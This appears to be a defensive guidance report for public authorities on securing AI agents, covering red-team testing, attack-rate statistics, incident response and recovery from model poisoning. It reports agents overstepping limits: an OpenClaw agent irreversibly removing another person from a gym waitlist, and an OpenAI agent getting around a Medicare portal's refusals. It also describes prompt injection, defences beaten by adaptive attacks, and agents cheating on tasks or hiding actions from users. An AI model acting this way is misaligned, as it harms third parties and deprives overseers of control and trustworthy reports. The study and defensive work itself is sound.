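Nobody attacked Boyd's agent, and nobody appears to have attacked the OpenClaw agent that a man called Andrew, in Australia, asked to book his morning gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent got around the booking restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. The account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Genie in the Wild* gives the period as several weeks. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move to the top. The agent tested this by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked it to undo the change, but it could not.

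The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April 2026, and ABC News reported it on 10 August. The story rests on the user's account, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* is worded cautiously for that reason. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded with a reminder the next day. It called the behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. In a hypothetical example from the May guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart.

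Andrew had asked a question, and the agent answered it by experimenting on a live system. A deployer can prevent this with ordinary permissions that let an agent look things up freely but require a person to approve any change. The Australian agency recommends such approval particularly when an agent's actions could affect other people. System C's developers should also have a separate copy of the refund system with invented claims, so that neither they nor the agent has a reason to test on real residents.

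Public bodies could just as easily be in the gym's position. A resident's personal agent might try to book a council tennis court or move its owner up a housing list. The agency therefore also advises organisations with online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. It is less clear who would be responsible for the harm. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber incident response organisation, notes that it could be the user, the software developer, the AI provider or the operator of the vulnerable site.

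### The Medicare portal

The other Australian case involved a government system. On 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way around this and retrieved both public and non-public files.

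OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and described the agent's contact with the Institute and two state bodies as normal. Marles's description was accurate for what the agent obtained, but the later documents show that it had been looking for more at the Institute.

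OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the incident, it emailed the agency that runs the portal, using a mailbox for vulnerability reports from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September and said the company had taken "way too long".

The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The review also suggested a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Legislation is expected in 2027. The recommendation on mandatory incident reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's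 *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government only to "consider" it. The government has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot judge the findings behind the recommendations.

The proposed duties apply to companies that develop frontier models, not to councils that only use them. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Department of Home Affairs has separately ordered a government-wide stocktake by March 2027 to find configuration weaknesses that agents could exploit. The minister responsible for the ageing Medicare portal has asked for its data to move to the government's main open data site.

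The incident is weak evidence about the agents a council might buy, because it involved an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public product. The gym case is less well documented, but it involved a tool that anyone could download. Together, the two cases justify a rule that an agent should stop when a system refuses its request. The May guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that software automatically restrict an agent that behaves unexpectedly. For System C, the code that passes on its requests could freeze a claim after one refusal and suspend the agent's credentials after three in an hour. The code also has to count refusals from other organisations' systems, since the agent might otherwise try one site after another.

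### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies advise organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work, but they say in the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. CISA's announcement says they operate in "mission-critical environments". Neither document gives figures. The agencies also recommend both human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation kept agents away from sensitive work.

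In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave softer advice. It told organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy and privileges as their confidence grew. It also encouraged using agents in cyber defence, which often requires access to sensitive systems. The May document contains both positions, since it also recommends a phased introduction with increasing access. A security officer could quote the May document to block System C or to approve it in stages, and the document does not specify what evidence would justify moving to the next stage.

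Taken literally, the advice looks too strict, because it would stop Ukraine's Diia.AI from issuing income certificates, which contain personal financial data. Malaysia's NACSA is more permissive. It asks for human approval of financial transfers, which assumes that agents will handle some. There is a good argument for judging a task's risk after the controls are in place. A limit in the payment system caps System C's losses whatever the model does, and the authority can afford to lose €10,000. The argument is weaker for confidential data, because nobody can make an address private again once an agent has disclosed it.

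Others think existing rules are too loose. In The Nightly's *'Science fiction'* (2026), experts called for urgent regulation of AI after the Medicare incident. Voluntary advice to deployers would not have constrained OpenAI's agent, and it will not constrain an agent that a stranger sends to a council's website. In the gym case, the agent harmed someone else even though booking an exercise class is about as low-risk and non-sensitive as a task can be. The agent's access mattered more than the task Andrew had given it, so a deployer should classify an agent by its access and by whether staff can reverse its actions.

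The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Many of System C's claims may be duplicates, where a resident has paid the same bill twice. An ordinary program can match the two payments and approve the refund without a language model. The agent could then read only the remaining claims and recommend a decision on each to an officer. After six months, the authority could compare those recommendations with the officers' decisions before deciding whether to let the agent approve small refunds within the daily limit.

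## Testing a system before and after it goes live

The fictional authority's email assistant, System B, is supposed to open only the sender's record, and its refund agent, System C, is not supposed to pay out more than €10,000 without an officer's approval. The authority has to attack both systems itself to find out whether those limits hold. Such a test can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. It usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, which means little without the test conditions.

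### What a test has to specify

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, has at least three published attack success rates per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest and reported a rate of 0.5%. The Decoder reported 4.7% in a benchmark of very strong attacks. Anthropic measured 1.4% when it tested the model as a browser agent, with new safeguards, against an adaptive attacker. The tests used different attackers, tasks and safeguards, so the rates can differ without contradicting each other.

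A test plan should therefore settle five things before anyone starts. For System B, they could be:

| Item | Test plan for System B |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can email the housing team from an unverified address; cannot see drafts or logs |
| Goal | Make the assistant open another resident's record or copy from it |
| Attempts | 60 different emails, each sent ten times |
| Tools connected | The same mailbox search, case records and draft folder as the live system, filled with invented residents |
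| Success | The access log shows the wrong record, or a draft contains a made-up reference number planted in that record |

Testers should know how the defences work, even if the attacker they are simulating does not. Otherwise, the test can only show the authority whether its system is safe from attackers who have not studied it.

The same system can get different results depending on how success is defined and which attempts are counted. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, an LLM judge put the attack success rate at 19.6%, while fixed rules put it at 15.4%. Contestants in the public contest succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%, but they requested a verdict on only 67,634 of those attempts. Dividing by that number instead gives 12.8%.

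Each possible attacker goal needs its own success rate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried five malicious tasks on an agent, and they succeeded 57% of the time on average. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that this average hid large differences in how often each task succeeded and how much harm it would do. One task was to send a harmless email, and another was to download and run a malicious program.

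The authority should also keep separate records of what the model tried to do and what the system allowed. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant request a neighbour's file and the database blocks the request, the model has failed but the safeguard has worked. An engineer can test that safeguard without the model by sending the forbidden request with the assistant's credential. Because the safeguard is ordinary code, it applies the same rule every time, so a few of these requests for each route to the records can be more informative than thousands of emails.

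Finally, the test should measure whether the system still does its job under attack, because an email that only stops System B from drafting a reply still affects a resident. In *INFUSE*, attacks cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 77.5% to 62.6%, as judged by an LLM.

### What an ordinary penetration test misses

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into an organisation's systems with its permission. They look for unpatched software, weak passwords, exposed servers and similar flaws. Suppose they test the first version of System B. The server is up to date, the login works and the database resists SQL injection, so the system passes, even though its account can open every housing record.

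Another tester then sends the housing team an email with a hidden instruction. The assistant opens a different tenant's record with its own valid credential, over an approved connection, and copies the address into a draft. Each component has worked as its designers intended, so examining them one by one finds nothing wrong. Testing the model alone in a chat window would also miss the problem, because the model has no records to open there. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, also depended on several components working together.

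Testers also have to check the system's actions, not only its replies. In most of the contest's scenarios, attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary to the user, so a tester who checked only the summary would have passed the agent.

Some tests should have no attacker, since agents can exceed their instructions unprompted. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often agents cheated on 25 tasks to score well without completing them. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. For System C, a tester could submit a valid claim, make the payment system refuse it and check that the agent stops.

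The authority still needs the ordinary penetration test. The attackers who took over Langflow servers used a conventional software flaw, which a test using only hostile emails would have missed. GOV.UK Chat had both kinds of test.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

David C's article for the UK's NCSC links to a study that changed the way many specialists interpret test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

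| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Extra training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Attackers always got past Data Sentinel; 95% for MELON |

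MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, provides the clearest comparison. Its developers reported that the AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks themselves against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and found success rates as low as 1%, while their adaptive attack exceeded 95%.

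Researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence. In the automated versions, software generated attacks, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next batch. When attacking detectors, the software also had access to the detector's confidence score for whether an input was an attack. More than 500 people attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On a selected set of scenarios, the people collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

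These rates do not predict what will happen to System B. The attackers had plenty of computing power and got far more feedback than a stranger who emails a council and never sees the draft. The defences were also tested on different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is the best of the 12. None of the 12 worked by restricting an agent's permissions in ordinary code, so the study is not evidence against designs such as CaMeL. The study is credible partly because many of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Google's own Model Armor was among the defences they beat.

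The study does undermine a common type of sales claim. A vendor whose product "blocks 99% of attacks" has often shown only that it blocks the attacks on a particular list. CAISI saw the same gap in its work with the UK's AI Security Institute on a 2024 Claude model, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest one written for that model succeeded 81%. The model is long out of date, but buyers should still ask whether the testers knew how the product worked and could change their attacks after each failure. If not, the vendor's figure only measures resistance to old attacks. A detector may be worth buying even then, since Nasr and colleagues found detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attackers.

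### What repetition does to a 1% success rate

Suppose attacks on System B succeed 1% of the time. Each attempt then has a 0.99 chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the odds of another, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in 299. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a public mailbox may have little protection even when the success rate per attempt sounds negligible.

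However, real attempts are seldom independent. If an attacker has written 100 emails, one of which always works while the other 99 never do, an email picked at random has a 1% chance of success. Sending that same email 100 times still gives a 1% chance, while sending each of the 100 emails once guarantees success. A 1% success rate per attempt can therefore mean anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts.

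Published results show this dependence. In the benchmark where Claude Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% rate for one attempt, the rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Attempts evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on its tests of the model, includes an example from July 2026. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of the successes came from a single scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If they had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one. A deployer with that result should restrict the one vulnerable workflow first, but could not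 identify it from the average alone.

Dependence can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, and an attack that works once may work elsewhere. In the contest, 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. If many councils use the same product, an attacker may need to find only one weakness to attack them all.

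The number of successful attacks a test finds can overstate the number of distinct weaknesses. In one competition, a contestant contributed 63 successful attacks with nearly identical wording, which together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The organisers had removed exact duplicates by comparing checksums, but changing a single character produces a new checksum. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of successful attacks may contain one attack repeated many times. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct weaknesses as well as the number of successful attempts.

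### What a zero shows

If 100 independent attempts on System B all fail, the true success rate could still be well above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03, or 3%*

If 100 test attacks all fail, the authority can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.) An attacker with a 3% success rate would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the authority would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

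The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a safety setting in its programming tool Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack. If all 720 runs had been independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would have been 0.4%. Repeats of one scenario tend to give the same result, so it would have been safer to count only 72 trials, which gives a limit of 4%. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

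A result of zero successful attacks may also apply only to the product tested. The Decoder based its suggestion that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers on a test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. Without them, and with the model reasoning in writing before it acted, attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios. A council that uses the same model through another company's product may not have those safeguards.

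### Results published in 2026

The public contest ran for three weeks, with 464 people attacking 13 models released in 2025 or earlier. Attacks succeeded between 0.5% of the time, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute helped with the study. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants broke every model at least once and that more capable models were not always safer.

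Much of the evidence on newer models comes from their developers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 system card in August. One independent source is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security firm launched on 1 December.

| Source | System | Test | Attack success rate |
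|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Claude Opus 5, coding | Automated attacker trained on earlier models; 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios; with added safeguards, 0.18% and 4 of 40 |
| Anthropic, July | Claude Opus 5, browser | Attacks by professional testers; 129 scenarios, ten attempts each | 3.7% of attempts; none with the strongest safeguards |
| TechRepublic, August | GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | OpenAI's automated attacker, through chat | About 0.05% |
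| TechRepublic, August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, indirect attacks | OpenAI's tests with tools and outside content | Averages of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
| iAfrica, December | Gemini 4 Argon; Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 2.3% and 94.3% within 15 attacks |

These rows do not reliably rank the models. In OpenAI's tests, Luna looked the safest of the company's three models and Sol the least safe. On a Gray Swan benchmark reported by Anthropic, the order was reversed, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two sets of figures can both be correct, because the tests used different attacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, although it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may have had some.

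A model's security test results for one use may not apply to another. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 ran without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browser attempts. A council choosing a model for an email assistant should not rely on either figure.

The tracker avoids some of these problems because one organisation tests many models in the same way. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings. It also does private testing for AI developers, and it created 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan still published a 94.3% attack success rate for an Nvidia model, which is mildly reassuring about the tracker's independence. The result also matters to departments that host open-weight models like this one, because they have to supply any extra safeguards themselves.

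### When to test again

A test result describes one configuration. The authority should repeat at least part of the test before any of these changes goes live:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version or setting | The full set of attacks, on the old and new versions side by side |
| New tool | Whether outside text can trigger it, and whether it refuses requests beyond its limits |
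| New data source | Attacks planted in that source |
| New permission | Requests just inside and just outside the limit, then attacks aimed at the worst action it allows |
| New system prompt or filter | The attacks it should stop, and a sample of ordinary work |

Settings belong on the list because their effects are hard to predict. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 reason in writing before it acted cut the success rate of coding attacks from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised the rate in the browser test from 17.8% to 31.5%. Switching between one company's models can have an even larger effect. In the same browser test, the rate was 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, about a thirtieth of the rate for Mythos 5.

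The authority should keep every attack that has worked and run it again in each test, but it also needs new ones. Developers learn from published attacks, and Anthropic has stopped using one benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Attackers also have an incentive to keep inventing new attacks. Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes when it relaunched its contest for the era of AI agents in October (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A yearly test with new attacks is therefore sensible even if the system has not changed.

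A quick retest can miss a serious decline in security. Suppose an update raises an attack's success rate from 0.2% to 2%. There would still be about a 36% chance that fifty independent attempts all fail. The direct checks on permissions are more dependable, and the authority can automate them to run after every update.

### Evidence for a body that cannot run its own tests

A town council without security testers can ask its supplier for a report on the product it will actually use, with the same tools connected. The report should give:

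- the date, the model version and the five conditions of the test
- the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, as well as the share of attempts
- the failures found, the fixes made and the results of the retest
- who did the testing and who paid for it

Suppliers may have few test results to pass on from the companies that develop their models. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published on prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic had results for four kinds of use, OpenAI had results for one, Meta had results on AgentDojo, and Google had none. Even a good result for the model doesn't cover the supplier's own connectors and permissions, so a 0.2% attack success rate for the model doesn't show how well the supplier's product resists attack. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who can explain how they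 reduce it.

The council can also run a small test of its own, with the supplier's agreement and invented data. Staff could give the assistant a document containing a harmless hidden request, such as to include an unusual word in its reply. If the word appears, the assistant follows hidden instructions, but if it doesn't, staff have learnt very little, for the same reason that a zero in a larger test proves little. A more useful step would be to ask the supplier for a live demonstration in which an engineer uses the assistant's account to request a record it should not be able to open. The council does not need a specialist to see whether the system refuses the request.

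## Detecting an incident, keeping services running and recovering

Testing will miss some weaknesses, so the fictional authority also has to notice when an attack on a live system succeeds. It then has to limit the damage, find out which residents the attack affected and keep the service running. This requires logs set up beforehand and a fallback that staff have practised.

### What to log

Ordinary security monitoring can miss an incident involving AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an attacker who manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data. The attacker may not need malware or a stolen password, and the network traffic looks like any other successful request, so only the text of the conversation would show what went wrong.

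The UK's NCSC therefore wants organisations to log plenty of data, up to the model's full input and output, along with any tool calls, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. For System B, the email assistant, the authority could keep these records:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the email and any retrieved text | Whether it contained a hidden instruction, and who wrote it |
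| Versions of the model, its settings and the standing instructions | Whether a change came before the fault, and which other requests ran on the same version |
| The output, before and after filtering | What the model tried to disclose and what staff received |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and result | Which records the assistant opened or tried to open |
| Changes to permissions, connectors and memory | When the assistant gained the access that an attacker used |

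All records of an email's handling need the same request number, so that an investigator can follow the email from arrival to draft. For retrieved documents, the log should contain the passage or identify a stored version of it, not just a link, because somebody may later edit the page.

Full logs grow quickly, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends storing them efficiently without losing critical information. For instance, the authority could store each version of its standing instructions once and record only the version number with each request.

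### Why failed tool calls matter

An attacker who emails System B usually cannot see its tools or permissions, so early attempts may involve a tool that does not exist or a record that System B is not permitted to open. The NCSC recommends monitoring failed calls live because they can be a sign that someone is refining an attack.

This warning sign appears only if the safeguards work. The first version of System B could open every housing record, so an injected request for a neighbour's file would have succeeded, leaving no failed request to notice. Once the authority limits the assistant to the sender's record, the same request fails and leaves a trace. Least privilege therefore makes attacks easier to detect as well as less harmful.

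Most failures will still have ordinary causes. Suppose System B makes 600 tool calls a day and 2% of them fail. An alert for every failure would interrupt staff 12 times a day, and they would soon ignore the alerts. If ten of the 12 failures are timeouts or mistyped case numbers and the other two are permission refusals, the software could list those two for a daily check. It could also alert an officer immediately when one email causes several refusals.

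An attack that works the first time may produce no failed calls. EchoLeak sent data out through an image that the victim's app loaded automatically. The authority should therefore also look for successful actions that do not fit the task, such as searches for several households prompted by one email, or a draft that contains another household's case number. Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) warns that a reworded attack may leave no obvious trace, so these checks are more useful than searching for suspicious phrases.

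The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests comparing an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour. If System B's written plan is to draft a reply about a boiler but it then searches for bank details, the software can pause it. A match between plan and behaviour is less informative, because an attacker who can influence the agent's actions can probably influence its written plan too.

### The privacy cost of full prompts

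Residents' emails to a housing team mention illness, debt and violence at home. A full log copies these details to a second place, where IT staff who would never open a housing file might read them. The log also weakens the limits on the assistant's access. System B can open only one household's record at a time, but someone who stole its log would get the emails and records of every household it had dealt with.

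Deleting logs quickly reduces this danger but destroys evidence. If the authority kept logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the records from the start of any incident that took five weeks to find.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for 90 days in an encrypted store that two people must open together, and to keep the tool calls, record numbers and version numbers for a year. After 90 days, investigators could still see which records the assistant had opened, but they could no longer read the instruction that caused it to open them. Staff should be able to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident. These periods are examples, and the authority would have to justify its own under data protection law.

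Automatic redaction helps remove card numbers and similar patterns, but it will miss a sentence such as "my ex-husband has found out where I live". It may also remove text that was part of an attack.

### The first hours of a response

At 10:00 on a Tuesday, an alert shows that System B tried to open four other households' records after reading one email. The database blocked three of the requests. It allowed the fourth because an engineer had forgotten to remove an old permission.

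The duty officer first suspends the assistant's access to records, search and drafts. Shutting down the model can wait, because without tools it cannot open another file, and shutting down the whole server first might erase prompts held only in its memory. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first and making containment reversible, so the officer disables the connectors rather than deleting them. The officer needs the authority to do this without calling a meeting. For a chatbot with no tools, such as System A, the harm comes from its answers, so staff should take the chat page offline.

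Disabling a connector stops the assistant from using it, but not an intruder who has copied its key. Staff therefore also revoke the key and check whether anyone has used it from elsewhere.

To preserve the evidence, the team exports the email, the full prompt, the output and the tool log, and records the exact model version and settings. *Incident response*, an annotated reading list, adds snapshots of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search index uses to match passages. If a supplier hosts the model, the authority also asks it to suspend deletion. Rerunning the prompt later may not reproduce the output, because a model can respond differently to identical text and the supplier may have replaced the version.

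**The team must find every affected decision.** The Isle of Man agency asks about the users and sessions involved, the prompts and retrieved content, the records opened, the tools called, any data sent outside and any changes to settings. For System B, the team must also search other emails for the same hidden text and check every record opened since the old permission took effect, because the attacker may have succeeded earlier without causing an alert.

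The authority tells regulators and the affected household what it knows. It then removes the hostile email and the old permission, and runs the original attack against a test copy of the system. If the attack fails, staff can restore the tools one at a time, starting with the one that saves drafts.

These steps overlap. Legal deadlines start when the authority becomes aware of an incident, so the first notice may be due before anyone has finished counting the affected records.

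### How the cause changes the order

| | Prompt injection | Poisoned model | Compromised supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Suspend the tools | Stop automatic retraining and withdraw the model | Disconnect the component and change every key it could have used |
| Evidence to save first | The prompt and the hostile document | The training data and old model versions | The authority's own connection logs, then the supplier's |
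| Where to look for harm | Requests that included the hostile text | Decisions made since the bad version went live | Everything the component could reach, including ordinary systems |
| Before restoring | Remove the text from mailboxes, indexes and agent memory | Install a clean version and test it | Verify a clean release and obtain evidence that the intruder is gone |

If staff act on scores from a poisoned model, suspending tools would do little, because the harm comes from the scores. A compromised supplier may have exposed keys that work without the model, as the Langflow attacks showed, so changing those keys is urgent. If staff do not yet know the cause, they can still suspend the tools, because suspension is quick and easy to undo.

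The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also treats these as separate problems in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework has sample playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection, false entries in an agent's memory and poisoned RAG documents. The group's *Defending AI Systems* adds that the playbooks also cover stolen cloud credentials and that each one includes detection, triage, containment and recovery. The group wrote the playbooks in CACAO, a standard machine-readable format for security workflows, but a small council could use them as checklists.

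### Recovering from five weeks of poisoning

The authority also has a small model that marks housing repair requests as urgent or routine. Every Sunday night, software retrains it from scratch on all past requests that staff and contractors have labelled, and the new version goes live on Monday morning. On Wednesday 4 March, a contractor starts labelling urgent damp complaints as routine. An officer discovers this at noon on Wednesday 8 April.

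The software retrained the model on 8, 15, 22 and 29 March and on 5 April, so five versions contain the poison. The newest clean version dates from 1 March. To be able to go back to it, the authority must have kept:

*five poisoned versions + one clean version = six versions*

Keeping only the live model and the four before it would have left the authority with nothing but poisoned versions. Nobody knows in advance how long poisoning will go unnoticed, so six versions are too few for a general rule. A small model takes up little storage, so the authority could keep 26 weekly versions, which would cover six months.

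To choose which version to restore, an engineer needs a history of the training data. Suppose tenants first complained on 25 March. Without that history, the engineer might restore the version of 22 March, which had already learned from more than two weeks of false labels. Its average accuracy might look normal, since damp complaints are only a small share of requests. If the authority recorded who added each label and when, the engineer can find the contractor's first false label and choose the version trained before it. The team should still test that version on damp complaints, because the contractor may have had an earlier account.

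Before reinstalling the old version, the team has to stop the weekly retraining. Otherwise, Sunday's retraining will use the false labels and poison the model a sixth time. The 1 March version is only a temporary replacement, because it lacks five weeks of genuine data. The team can remove the contractor's labels, retrain the model on the rest and compare the result with the old version before release. If each week's model had started from the previous one instead of from scratch, the team would have to both remove the labels and resume training from the 1 March version.

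The decisions that need review start on Monday 9 March, when the first poisoned version went live. The clean model handled requests from 4 to 8 March, although the poisoning had already begun. At 40 requests a day, the system made 1,200 decisions over the 30 full days from 9 March to 7 April, and another 20 on the morning of 8 April.

Staff can run all 1,220 requests through the clean version and start with those that it marks as urgent but the poisoned versions marked as routine. A difference does not prove that poisoning caused the original decision. The clean version also makes mistakes, so if 90 requests differ, staff also check a random sample of the other 1,130. If they find no errors in 150 requests, the true error rate could still be about 2%, or roughly 23 households. The authority might accept that for dripping taps, but it should read every request marked as routine that mentions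 damp, even if the clean version also marks it as routine.

Keeping copies of a system abroad protects a service from the loss of its buildings, but not from a poisoned model, because an up-to-date copy would include the poisoned model. Estonia is building a cloud-based system so that it could govern from abroad if another country occupied it, according to Eurasia Review's *Tallinn Building Cloud-Based Digital Government To Run Estonia Under Occupation*, an opinion piece based on reporting by Politico.

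### Reporting deadlines

The main European deadlines apply whether or not an incident involves AI:

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Covered organisations, for a significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours; final report within a month of the fuller notice |
| GDPR, in its EU and UK versions | The organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours to the regulator unless a risk to people is unlikely; people at high risk without undue delay |
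| Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | 24 hours, then 72 hours, for severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting; a final report later |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations | Operators of essential services | 72 hours |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR time limit for reporting a data breach to 96 hours, so EU bodies should check the current text. The bill before the UK Parliament would add a requirement for the organisations it covers to give a first notice within 24 hours.

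If NIS2 applied to the System B incident, the early warning would be due by 10:00 on Wednesday and the fuller notice by 10:00 on Friday. The early warning has to state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, which can be hard to judge when an AI system misbehaves. A suspicion is enough, and the authority can correct it later. Disclosing one housing record would probably not be a significant incident under NIS2, but it could still be a serious data breach under the GDPR if it put someone in the household in danger.

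### Working without the AI system

A service can continue while its AI system is off if staff do the work by hand, a simpler program takes over, or a second supplier provides another model.

Manual work needs enough people. At six minutes a claim, two officers working six hours a day each could just keep up with the 120 daily claims handled by System C, the refund agent. If they are out of practice and need nine minutes a claim, they will complete only 80 a day, and 600 claims will be waiting after 15 working days. Their accounts may also have expired, or the paper form may include a field that no longer exists.

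ANSSI's warning that staff may lose the ability to take over from the agent therefore also applies to capacity. The authority can reduce this risk by having officers process every claim by hand one day a month. This also shows managers how long a claim takes by hand and gives them human decisions to compare with the agent's.

A simpler program can keep part of the service going without the weaknesses of a language model. Website search can replace System A, and code that finds duplicate payments can do part of System C's work. Residents who would have emailed System B can choose from a fixed list of topics on a web form, which sends each request to the right team but does not draft a reply.

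All three of the authority's systems depend on the same model company, so a second supplier helps only if it does not depend on that company too. The authority also has to test the second model in advance, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. A second supplier is better suited to an outage than to an attack, because in the public contest described earlier, attacks that had worked on one model often worked on others.

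### Estonia's list of services that must not fail

No authority can rehearse a full replacement for everything it runs. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a country decide in advance which functions must survive an attack, and calls these the Minimum Viable State. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs presents the white paper as a contribution to debate, so it is not Estonian law. Two of the ten authors work for Nortal, a technology company that also publishes the full text.

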